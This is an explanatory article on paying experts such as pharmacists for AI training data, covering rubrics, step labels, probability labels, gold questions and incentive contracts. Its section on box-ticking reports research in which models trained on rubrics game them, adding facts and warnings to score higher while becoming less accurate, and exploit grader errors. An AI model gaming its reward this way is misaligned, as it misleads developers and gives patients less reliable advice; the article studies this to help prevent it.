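| States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
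| Tells the patient not to take ibuprofen without a doctor's agreement | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Names acetaminophen as a usually safer painkiller | +4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Names at least one warning sign of bleeding | +4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Uses words that most patients would understand | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| States that ordinary doses of ibuprofen are safe with warfarin | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 25** | | **−3** | **21** | **22** |
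| **Score** | | **−12%** | **84%** | **88%** |

Suppose the long answer also tells a patient who has already taken ibuprofen to skip the next two days of warfarin. That advice could lead to a blood clot, but the long answer still scores higher because the pharmacist didn't anticipate the advice when writing the rubric.

Rubrics have an advantage over a simple pass or fail because they give partial credit. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If all of them get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. A rubric can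 still rank those eight failures, so the model can learn from them.

### HealthBench and its automatic grader

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known set of rubrics written by experts. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians took part. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

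OpenAI used its GPT-4.1 model as the grader and checked it against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data for that check, 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. For "met" verdicts, this measure combines the share of the grader's verdicts that were right with the share of the physicians' verdicts that it found. It does the same for "not met" and averages the two results. Macro-F1 is low for a grader that always answers "met", just as it is for a rater who always clicks "safe". Physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so always answering "met" would be 77% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

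*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the graded examples. The grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.707 for agreement with physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 for agreement with one another. The grader therefore agrees with a typical doctor about as well as another doctor would. This doesn't establish that its grades are right, since doctors split on 22.5% of the cases.

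The check also covered only 34 criteria, which HealthBench applies to many conversations. Nearly all of its 48,562 criteria are specific to one conversation. GPT-4.1 may well be better at judging those, because it is easier to tell whether an answer mentions bleeding than whether it shows suitable caution, but these figures don't establish that.

Physicians can also write criteria that are wrong. HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with medical guidelines, mostly by using a language model and checking the results by hand. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. A 3% error rate is low for human work, but a mistaken criterion is a consistent error, which training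 picks up.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether rubrics make better training signals than simpler scores. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. In most versions, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers during training. These versions differed in the information the grader had.

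| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying experts' answers (fine-tuning) | 20.4% |
| A plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A rating from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics beat plain ratings by 10.9 points, but showing the grader a good answer achieved most of that gain. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model derived from a reference answer. Based on these results, a developer could buy the pharmacist's $40 answer and have a model turn it into criteria, instead of buying the $60 rubric. Scale AI sells expert data, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

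HealthBench grades by rubric, which favors a model trained on rubrics. But in a separate science experiment, rubrics also beat plain ratings by up to a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. The grader's reliability is a bigger worry. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on only 82.9% of medical criteria.

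Later work at Surge AI, which also sells expert data, supports using human authors. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 900 workplace tasks, such as scheduling and business writing, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. The share of criteria the model met on unseen tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, roughly the level of a model 60 times larger without this training. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two tests by other organizations. These gains are large, but they come from a single training run. The team also did not train a comparison model with a simpler reward, so the experiment shows that expert rubrics work but not whether they are worth their price.

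Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, needed far less expert time. Experts graded about 100 examples of a model rewriting search queries and explained their grades, and the team condensed the explanations into four criteria. Training with those criteria improved search results by up to 6% compared with a pass-or-fail reward. Their reward also included an automatic search score that gave partial credit, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the experts. Still, the same approach would be inexpensive for a drug-safety team, at perhaps $2,000.

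### How rubrics reward box-ticking

Mahmoud and colleagues found that training can fit a model too closely to its rubric. They trained a model on medical questions with a strong grader. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete than the original's, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

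The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model can earn more points by adding facts, warnings and headings, and some of the added facts will be false. An expert can list what an answer about warfarin should include far more easily than all the ways the answer could go wrong.

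In that experiment, software wrote the rubrics and AI models did the judging, so the result might be milder if doctors did both. HealthBench, which physicians wrote, is less lopsided, with 76% of the weight on inclusion. Even so, writing criteria about mistakes is the obvious use of expensive expert time. Gunjal and colleagues found that dropping the model-written criteria about mistakes made no difference to the result. They suggest those criteria were too generic because anticipating a model's errors takes human experience. A pharmacist who reads 20 of the chatbot's answers before writing the rubric will probably find the advice about skipping warfarin.

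Developers can also make a rubric harder to exploit. They could cap the score of any answer that contains a dangerous statement, so that it can't make up the lost points by meeting easy criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, and proposes repairing weak rubrics before training begins. Models also exploit the grader's mistakes, which is a separate problem from a badly written rubric.

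### Verdicts on reasoning steps

The chatbot may have reached its answer about ibuprofen like this:

1. Warfarin slows blood clotting.
2. Ibuprofen usually has little effect on the blood test that doctors use to monitor warfarin.
3. So ibuprofen does not add to the risk of bleeding.
4. So ordinary doses are fine.

The pharmacist marks the first two steps correct and the third wrong, because ibuprofen causes bleeding in other ways, by irritating the stomach and weakening platelets, and can stop there. A single verdict of "unsafe" would not have shown which step was wrong, so that would have had to be inferred during training.

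OpenAI's finding that step labels work well in mathematics comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team trained a reward model to predict the labels, using the same kind of loss as for written answers, with the label as the token to predict. A solution's score was the probability that every step was correct:

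`Score = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n`

Here `q_i` is the reward model's probability that step `i` is correct, and `n` is the number of steps. If the four steps about ibuprofen got 0.98, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.50, the score would be about 0.02, because one step with a very low probability is enough to give the whole answer a low score.

The team tested the reward model on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, having it choose among 100 model-written solutions to each. It chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The two had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that controlled for this difference. The team estimated that labeling mainly convincing wrong solutions made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on solutions chosen at random. A buyer of drug-safety labels could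 do the same by sending pharmacists the answers that the reward model scores highly but that contradict a reference source.

Step labels go wrong when the expert expects a particular line of reasoning. A pharmacist who always reasons from how drugs act in the body might reject a step that argues from hospital admission figures, although both approaches can lead to the right advice. Training on such labels would teach the model to avoid valid but unfamiliar reasoning. To limit this, Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers the final answer but not a worked solution. The neutral option also let labelers avoid marking a step wrong when it was only unusual.

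Cheaper alternatives to mathematicians' labels soon appeared. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists methods that need no human labels, such as having a model continue many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. This requires an answer that software can check. Advice to patients often has no such answer, so human step labels may still be worth buying there.

### Probabilities

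Two pharmacists can both click "unsafe" when one is certain and the other is barely persuaded. Asking for a probability keeps that difference and adds only seconds once they have checked the answer. Suppose a pharmacist puts the chance that the ibuprofen answer is unsafe at 90%. The developer can train a model to predict that number with this loss:

`Loss = −[q·log(p) + (1 − q)·log(1 − p)]`

In this formula, `q` is the pharmacist's probability and `p` is the model's. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. If `q` is 0.9, the loss is 0.69 when `p` is 0.5, 0.33 when `p` is 0.9, and 0.47 when `p` is 0.99. An ordinary "unsafe" click sets `q` to 1, so training always pushes the model towards complete certainty on that answer.

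The resulting model lets the developer choose how cautious to be. The developer could block any answer with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe and send those between 1% and 5% to a human. The weak point is that "How likely is this answer to be unsafe?" is ambiguous. It could mean the chance that a typical patient comes to harm, which is small, or the chance that senior pharmacists would reject the answer, which is large, so the developer must say which it means. People also round heavily and use 50% to mean "no idea". They need an incentive to report what they really believe, which depends on how the developer pays them.

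### Instructions, pilots and item order

Survey researchers have known for decades that the wording of a question changes the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites the classic example that people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Pharmacists may likewise label an answer differently if asked "Would you block this answer?" instead of "Would you approve this answer?"

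The layout of the labeling task also affects the labels. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) summarizes an experiment that gave people the same labeling task in five designs. The share of posts they labeled as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34%, and the choice of design alone changed the accuracy of models trained on the labels by about two percentage points. Pharmacists' labels may vary less, because drug interactions are less a matter of opinion than hate speech is, and opinions are more sensitive to wording, but a better layout adds no cost.

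Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that people corrected an AI system's suggestions less often when they had to type in the right value for each error they flagged. A developer that asks for a written explanation only for "unsafe" ratings therefore makes "safe" the easier choice. It would do better to ask for a short reason for either rating, or to collect corrections in a separate task. Showing pharmacists the chatbot's own verdict first is also risky, because people tend to go along with it.

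Beck also found that people became slightly less likely to label posts as hateful or offensive as a session went on. If all the pharmacists see the 2,000 answers in the same order, they will all be tired when they judge the last few hundred. Eckman and colleagues recommend a different random order for each person. This spreads the drift evenly across the answers but doesn't remove it, so shorter sessions also help. When the pharmacists compare two answers, the developer should also randomize which one appears on the left.

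Before paying for the full batch, the developer should run a pilot. Three pharmacists can judge 30 answers each for $900 and then discuss the ones they disagreed on. Some disagreements come from the instructions. "Is this answer accurate and clear?" combines two questions, and "unsafe" needs a definition that stays on the screen, such as "a patient who followed this advice could come to serious harm". Other disagreements arise because the case lacks information, such as the patient's age or dose. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed about a HealthBench answer, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. However, missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

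Rubrics need their own pilot because the grader is software. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), clinicians put one expected or prohibited behavior in each criterion and never scored the same claim twice. Single-behavior criteria guard against giving full credit to partial answers. Of the wrongly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 36% had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. But Mehta and colleagues warn against splitting criteria too finely, because the fragments can give credit to answers that are confidently wrong.

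They also recommend that the author grade an answer by hand, check that the software agrees, then edit the answer so that the verdict should change and check again. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration until the author defined the term. For the warfarin rubric, the pharmacist could change "don't take ibuprofen" to "don't take ibuprofen on an empty stomach". If the grader still awards the six points for telling the patient not to take ibuprofen, the criterion needs rewriting before training begins.

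## Hiring experts and paying by questions with known answers

Once the developer has tested its questions, it needs to find pharmacists who can answer them and give those pharmacists a reason to spend ten minutes on each one. Questions whose answers the developer already knows can help with both.

### Credentials and trial tasks

Checking a pharmacist's license is quick and screens out people who know no pharmacology. But a license doesn't show whether a pharmacist will notice a chatbot's mistake, or whether two pharmacists will agree. The physicians who checked HealthBench's grader disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases.

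Mercor's hiring process starts with an interview. The former journalist whom 凤凰网 interviewed turned on her camera and spoke to an AI interviewer called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. She received a job offer weeks later and had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. An interview like this mostly tests how well people talk about their work, whereas a trial task requires them to do some of it.

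Research on ordinary hiring favors testing applicants with a trial of the work. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review put the correlation with later job performance at 0.54 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the actual job, compared with 0.18 for years of experience and 0.10 for years of education. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the statistical corrections in such reviews were too large, and they lowered the figures to 0.33 for work samples and 0.07 for experience. These reviews covered ordinary jobs, not labeling for AI, and a license is a stricter filter than years of education. Still, they are a good reason not to rank licensed pharmacists by years of experience.

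A trial of 20 drug answers takes a pharmacist 200 minutes and costs $200. A trial this short is enough to reject someone who is guessing, but not to rank competent people. If one applicant is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the weaker one will score at least as well about one time in four. Applicants also try harder in a trial than they will after they are hired, so the trial measures ability better than diligence. The developer should require a license, pay for a short trial, and keep checking the work of the people it hires.

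### Pay in late 2026

*The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from platforms' public listings, compared advertised pay on December 4, 2026. The table shows the platforms with the highest and lowest median hourly rates in four fields.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
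| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of the gap exists because platforms recruit in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, Surge AI's median for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. The platforms may also want people with different qualifications within a category, since medicine includes both surgeons and nursing students. In October, PYMNTS reported offers of $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

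These are advertised rates, so they don't show what people earned or how many hours of work they got. They also leave out the recruiter's share. If a recruiter passes on two thirds of what it charges to the expert, as Mercor does, a developer pays $90 an hour for a pharmacist who receives $60.

### Hourly pay, piece rates and bonuses

Data companies hire experts as hourly contractors, according to Rutgers University's account of research by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol. An hourly rate gives a pharmacist no reason to rush, but also no reason to concentrate. A piece rate of $10 a label rewards speed, because a pharmacist who spends two minutes on each label instead of ten earns $300 an hour instead of $60.

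Piece rates work well when the buyer can see the output. In a study by the economist Edward Lazear, an auto-glass company switched from hourly wages to paying for each unit installed, and its workers' performance rose significantly. A buyer of labels can easily count them but can't easily judge their quality.

Mason and Watts (2009) tested whether higher piece rates improve the quality of work on Mechanical Turk. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but did them no better. Mason and Watts proposed that workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others.

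Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay can improve the quality of work on some tasks. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find 20 misspellings that the team had planted in an article. Everyone got 50 cents. Some were also offered a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found, and this group found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally did just as well, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of $0.97 for those who had to earn it.

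The bonus didn't help on every task, as this table shows.

| Task | Did people who spent longer do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misspellings | Yes, 0.42 more per minute | 1.3 more found |
| Spotting differences between images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Better than every other pay scheme tested |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | Little or none, with accuracy already at 95.2% |
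| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | None, with accuracy at 75.4% |

The speech task had plenty of room for improvement, but listening for longer didn't help people who couldn't make out the words. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend that buyers run a pilot at a fixed rate and compare the time people spend with the quality of their work. The developer could make this comparison for the drug answers in the pilot it runs before buying the full batch. If pharmacists who take ten minutes are no more accurate than those who take three, a bonus for accuracy will probably be wasted, and the developer should spend the money on better reference material or different pharmacists.

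The size of the bonus also matters. A five-cent bonus on the 50-cent task had no effect, while each additional dollar produced about 1.4 more corrections. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students who got a very small payment for each correct answer did worse than students who got none, perhaps because the payment weakened their own wish to do well. A token bonus could similarly weaken the motivation of a pharmacist who is careful out of professional pride.

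Even a flat payment can give workers a reason to be careful. When Ho and colleagues promised workers their 50 cents for finding a single error, those workers found 1.5 fewer errors than workers who had received no such promise. Evidently, many people worked harder when they feared that the buyer would reject poor work. An hourly expert has a similar reason to be careful if good work leads to more work, but that incentive weakens when projects end without warning. The former journalist's first Mercor project paused two days after she started and was canceled a few days later. When the next offer came on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes' notice, she accepted it and worked until she had to sleep. Working that way may have increased her output, but it is unlikely to have helped her accuracy.

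*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, compared paid workers with volunteers on a difficult task. Pay schemes that cost about the same led to differences in the quality of the work and the time workers spent on it.

### The bonus contract

A gold question is one that the developer already knows the answer to and hides among the others. Suppose each pharmacist gets a batch of 100 drug answers to judge, and senior pharmacists have already settled the correct judgments for 20 of them. Judging the batch carefully takes $1,000 worth of the pharmacist's time. The developer pays a bonus if the pharmacist judges at least 16 of those 20 correctly, and nothing otherwise.

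| How the pharmacist works | Cost of effort | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Careful on all 100 | $1,000 | 95.7% |
| Careful on 75, coin toss on 25 | $750 | 63.0% |
| Coin toss on all 100 | $0 | 0.6% |

If the bonus is *B* dollars, an expert earns 0.957*B* − 1,000 dollars on average by working carefully and 0.006*B* dollars by tossing a coin. Careful work pays more if *B* is above about $1,052.

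With that bonus, however, the pharmacist does best by guessing on a few answers. Guessing on five of the 100 saves $50 of effort but lowers the chance of the bonus by only four percentage points, which is worth about $42. For the pharmacist to do best by judging all 100 carefully, the 100th careful judgment must raise the expected bonus by at least the $10 it costs. That judgment raises the chance of the bonus by about 0.64 percentage points, so the bonus must be about $1,570.

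Preventing the last few guesses is therefore expensive. With a $1,570 bonus, a careful pharmacist earns $1,502 per batch on average, for work that costs $1,000. Only 80 answers in each batch are new, so the developer needs 24 batches to cover the 1,900 it hasn't settled, and pays about $36,000. A flat fee of $10 a label would cost $19,000 for those answers. With a $1,100 bonus, the pharmacist would guess on four or five answers in each 100 and earn about $1,015 on average. Most developers would do better to pay the smaller bonus and accept those guesses.

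These figures assume that the lazy pharmacist tosses a coin instead of always clicking "safe". If the developer draws its gold questions at random, always clicking "safe" wins the bonus 63% of the time, and careful work is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds $3,056. If 10 of the 20 gold questions are unsafe, a pharmacist who always clicks "safe" gets 10 right and never wins the bonus.

Adding unsafe gold questions also encourages pharmacists to click "unsafe" more often. Consider a batch with 10 safe and 10 unsafe gold questions, plus 80 ordinary answers, of which 16 are unsafe. Of the 26 unsafe answers, 10 count toward the bonus, but only 10 of the 74 safe ones do. Missing a dangerous answer is therefore almost three times as likely to lose the pharmacist a point as raising a false alarm. A pharmacist who wants the bonus should click "unsafe" whenever the chance of danger is above 26%,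 not 50%. A developer that worries more about missed dangers than false alarms may welcome this, but it should state the 26% threshold in the instructions so that everyone applies the same standard.

### Why extra gold questions help slowly

More gold questions should separate careful pharmacists from careless ones more reliably. Suppose the developer quadruples everything: 400 answers per batch, 80 gold questions, a pass mark of 64 and a bonus of $6,280. A pharmacist who stays careful then misses the bonus 0.2% of the time instead of 4.3%.

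But the pharmacist can do this calculation too. Because the bonus is almost certain, guessing occasionally barely lowers the pharmacist's expected pay, and the most profitable choice is to guess on about 7% of the answers. The chance of missing the bonus then rises to 2.3%. The extra gold questions have made the test more precise, but the pharmacist has used much of that precision to work less.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, prove that this happens in general. In their model, the company first announces a base salary and a bonus. The annotator then chooses a level of effort, which the company can't see. The company estimates that effort from *n* gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. When the estimate follows a bell curve, the annotator's best choice satisfies this condition:

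`B × √(n / 2π) × exp(−n(e − t)² / 2) = c(e)`

Here `B` is the bonus, `e` is the annotator's effort, `t` is the pass mark and `c(e)` is the cost of a little more effort. The left side is what that extra effort adds to the expected bonus. This gain is large near the pass mark and falls quickly above it, so the annotator stops slightly above the mark. That distance shrinks roughly in line with √(log n / n). Because the annotator moves closer to the mark as the test improves, the chance of missing the bonus shrinks only in line with 1/√(n log n).

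The company's loss from being unable to see effort shrinks at the same rate. Going from 100 gold questions to 400 cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.3. If the annotator's effort stayed fixed, the chance of an undeserved failure would fall exponentially. The loss arises because the model's annotators dislike risk, so the company must pay them extra to accept an uncertain bonus. If they didn't mind risk, the company could check a single answer and attach an enormous bonus to it.

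Their companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, shows that a sliding scale, where pay rises steadily with the number of correct gold answers, does better. The company's loss then shrinks in line with 1/n, where n is the number of gold questions, so four times as many questions cut the loss to a quarter. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other contract can make the loss shrink faster when people can choose any level of effort.

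A sliding scale also saves money in the pharmacists' case. Suppose the developer goes back to batches of 100 with 20 gold questions, and pays $141 for each correct gold answer beyond the tenth. A careful pharmacist gets 18 right on average and earns $1,128, compared with $1,502 under the pass mark that secures full care. Someone who tosses a coin earns about $124, slightly less than the careful pharmacist's $128 profit, and cutting a few corners no longer increases profit. Someone who always clicks "safe" earns nothing, provided "unsafe" is the right answer to half the gold questions. Liu and colleagues still see a use for pass marks, because these give the company clearer control over how much effort people put in.

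### Which questions to use as gold

Liu and colleagues draw two practical rules from their model. A gold question needs an answer that careful people agree on, because otherwise a wrong answer may be an honest difference of opinion. It also has to look like the other questions, or people will put effort only into the gold questions.

To find suitable questions, they use a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and pick the pairs where its confidence is highest. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. They suggest that human experts check the selected pairs. This check is essential for answers about drugs, because a reward model can assign high confidence to a wrong claim about a drug interaction.

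They tested the second rule with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each annotator read nine pairs of chatbot answers and picked the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

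| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven, after passing | After failing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed the disguised questions did better on the rest, which is some evidence that a short trial task predicts later work. It is much less certain that the disguised questions predict it better than the survey-style check does. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, which is less than a third of one question per person, and each comes from only 45 people. With two gold questions, someone tossing a coin would pass a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred. They chose the seven other questions because they had fairly clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about difficult cases. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment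 also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

### Asking the same question twice

Where careful people disagree, gold questions are hard to find. In their companion paper, Liu and colleagues propose showing some questions to the same person twice and checking whether the answers match. They expect a match with this probability:

`P(match) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2`

As before, `η` is the share of items the person labels carefully, and `δ` is how often a careful person's second answer is no better than a random pick. If `δ` is 0.1, someone who is always careful matches 95% of the time, someone who is careful on three quarters of the items matches 84%, and someone who always tosses a coin matches 50%.

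Comparing the person's answers with an expert's gives a weaker signal when opinions are divided. If careful people split 80 to 20 on a typical question, the term `1 − δ` is replaced by a measure of agreement that equals only 0.36, and the developer would need roughly six times as many checks to measure effort equally well. Repeated questions also don't require a senior expert's time.

But repeated questions catch only random carelessness. A pharmacist who always clicks "safe" is consistent, and so is one who believes that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it. For the drug answers, where most questions have a right answer, repeated questions can supplement gold but can't replace it. They are more useful for matters such as tone, though an annotator could still be consistent by always choosing the longer answer. Comparing different people's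 answers is another way to estimate reliability without gold.

### Double or nothing

So far, the pharmacist has had to click "safe" or "unsafe" even when unsure. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes a pay scheme that gives people a financial incentive to click "don't know" only when they are unsure.

The developer picks a threshold *T*, the lowest confidence at which it wants a worker to answer. The payment starts at a small amount. Each correct gold answer multiplies it by 1/*T*, each skipped gold question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong gold answer reduces it to zero. In Shah and Zhou's example, *T* is 50% and there are three gold questions. The payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents.

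The pharmacist maximizes the expected payment by answering when their confidence is above *T* and skipping when it is below. Suppose the payment stands at *m* dollars before some gold question, and the pharmacist believes an answer is right with probability *p*. Skipping keeps *m*. Answering gives *m*/*T* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, for an average of *pm*/*T*, which is more than *m* exactly when *p* is greater than *T*. The comparison doesn't depend on *m*, so the results on other questions don't change it. The pharmacist doesn't know which questions are gold, so the best strategy is to apply the rule to all of them.

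Reducing the payment to zero for one mistake seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou started from a much milder requirement, that someone who gets every attempted gold question wrong should receive the minimum payment, here taken as zero. They call this "no free lunch" and prove that their scheme is the only incentive-compatible one that meets it.

The proof begins with a pharmacist whose confidence is exactly *T*. That pharmacist must be indifferent between answering and skipping, whatever happened on the other questions:

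`T × pay(right) + (1 − T) × pay(wrong) = pay(skip)`

1. Suppose one gold answer is wrong and the pharmacist skipped the rest. Every attempted answer is wrong, so the payment is zero.
2. Now replace one of the skips with an answer. The equation says that a weighted average of `pay(right)` and `pay(wrong)` must equal the payment for skipping, which is zero. Payments can't be negative, so both must be zero.
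3. Repeat this for the remaining skips. Any set of answers that includes a mistake pays zero.
4. With `pay(wrong)` equal to zero, the equation becomes `pay(right) = pay(skip) / T`. Each correct answer must therefore multiply the payment by 1/*T*.

The scheme also pays very little to people who guess. Under a scheme that pays separately for each correct answer, someone who tosses a coin gets half the maximum payment on average, however many gold questions there are. Double or nothing halves that average with each additional gold question.

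Double or nothing has to pay something to people who skip every question. If it paid them zero, a pharmacist who was unsure about every question would do better to guess at one of them. Using more gold questions reduces the payment for skipping everything, but makes careful experts more likely to get nothing. Suppose *T* is 75%, and the developer sets the maximum payment so that a pharmacist who is 90% confident in every answer, and right 90% of the time, averages $1,000. With 5 gold questions, this pharmacist gets nothing 41% of the time, while someone who skips the whole batch gets $402. With 20, skipping everything pays only $26, but the careful pharmacist gets nothing 88% of the time. Few professionals would accept either contract as their whole income, so double or nothing is best used as a modest bonus on top of regular pay.

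Shah and Zhou tested double-or-nothing pay in nine experiments on Mechanical Turk, with tasks such as recognizing images and transcribing speech. In each experiment, 35 people were simply paid for each correct answer, 35 had a skip button with double-or-nothing pay, and 35 could also state how confident they were. The share of wrong answers among attempted questions was much lower with the skip button, and the total cost was similar or lower. When the researchers combined several people's answers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice experiments, the skip button reduced errors in most comparisons, often by half or more.

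In the experiment, the people without a skip button also had a different pay scheme, so the button alone may have produced much of the improvement. Shah and Zhou point out that people who see a pay scheme for a few minutes, for small sums, won't fully understand it. Shah and Zhou also wouldn't expect moderately different payments to change the results much. The theory matters more for pharmacists who label thousands of answers and have time to work out the best strategy. But it assumes that they know how sure they are, and doesn't cover whether they will spend ten minutes becoming surer.

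### Leaked answers and easy questions

Gold questions stop working once people can recognize them. With 100 settled answers and 24 batches, the developer uses each gold question about five times but each ordinary answer only once, so two pharmacists who compare notes will know that any question they have both seen is gold.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, automated this kind of cheating with a browser plug-in. It sends what each worker sees to a central server, which works out which questions are probably gold. This works because there are few gold questions, and it still works when the buyer randomizes the questions or generates new ones with software. The same researchers later found, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, that people who used the plug-in spent more time on the suspected gold questions but didn't neglect the others,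 so their work improved overall. Buyers shouldn't rely on this, since people who join a researcher's experiment may be more conscientious than those who install such a tool to save time.

The developer can make gold questions harder to spot by sending each ordinary answer to several pharmacists, so that repeats are less revealing, and by retiring gold questions after a few uses. But the developer can't tell from gold questions whether a judgment came from the pharmacist or from a chatbot the pharmacist consulted.

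Even secret gold questions are usually too easy. The developer needs answers that are beyond dispute, so it keeps the cases on which senior pharmacists agreed and drops the ones they argued about. Choosing questions by a reward model's certainty also favors easy cases. The experts' answers to difficult cases, which are the best reason to hire them, then go unchecked.

Suppose half of the drug answers are easy and half are hard. A pharmacist who glances at each one gets 95% of the easy ones right and guesses on the hard ones, getting half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 72.5%. If all 20 gold questions are easy, this pharmacist wins the bonus 99.7% of the time, more often than the careful pharmacist in the earlier example. If half of the gold questions are hard, the chance falls to roughly one in three.

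Senior pharmacists can fix both problems by choosing the gold questions after a pharmacist submits a batch. They pick 20 questions from the batch, at random or with extra weight on answers they suspect are unsafe, and settle the correct answers. Nobody can leak the gold questions in advance, and hard cases turn up as often as they do in the real work. This takes 20 senior judgments per batch, and the pharmacist has to wait for the bonus. The senior pharmacists will also disagree about some of the hard cases. The developer should leave those out of the bonus calculation but count them to estimate how much of the work the bonus doesn't cover.

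## Paying for honest forecasts and training models on them

Gold questions need an answer that the developer already has, but the developer has to wait to learn how a forecast turns out. Suppose a pharmacist says there is a 70% chance that the regulator will add a warning about a pair of drugs within a year. Even after a year, the developer can't tell from the outcome whether 70% was the right number, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. So the developer needs a payment formula under which the pharmacist earns the most, on average, by reporting what they believe.

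### Why the Brier and logarithmic rules reward honesty

The obvious payment formula rewards exaggeration. Suppose the developer pays a dollar multiplied by the probability that the pharmacist gave to whatever happened, and the pharmacist believes the warning is 70% likely to appear. Reporting 70% earns 70 cents if the warning appears and 30 cents if it doesn't, for an average of 58 cents. Reporting 100% earns a dollar if the warning appears and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of 70 cents. Under this linear payment, anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not earns the most on average by claiming to be certain of it.

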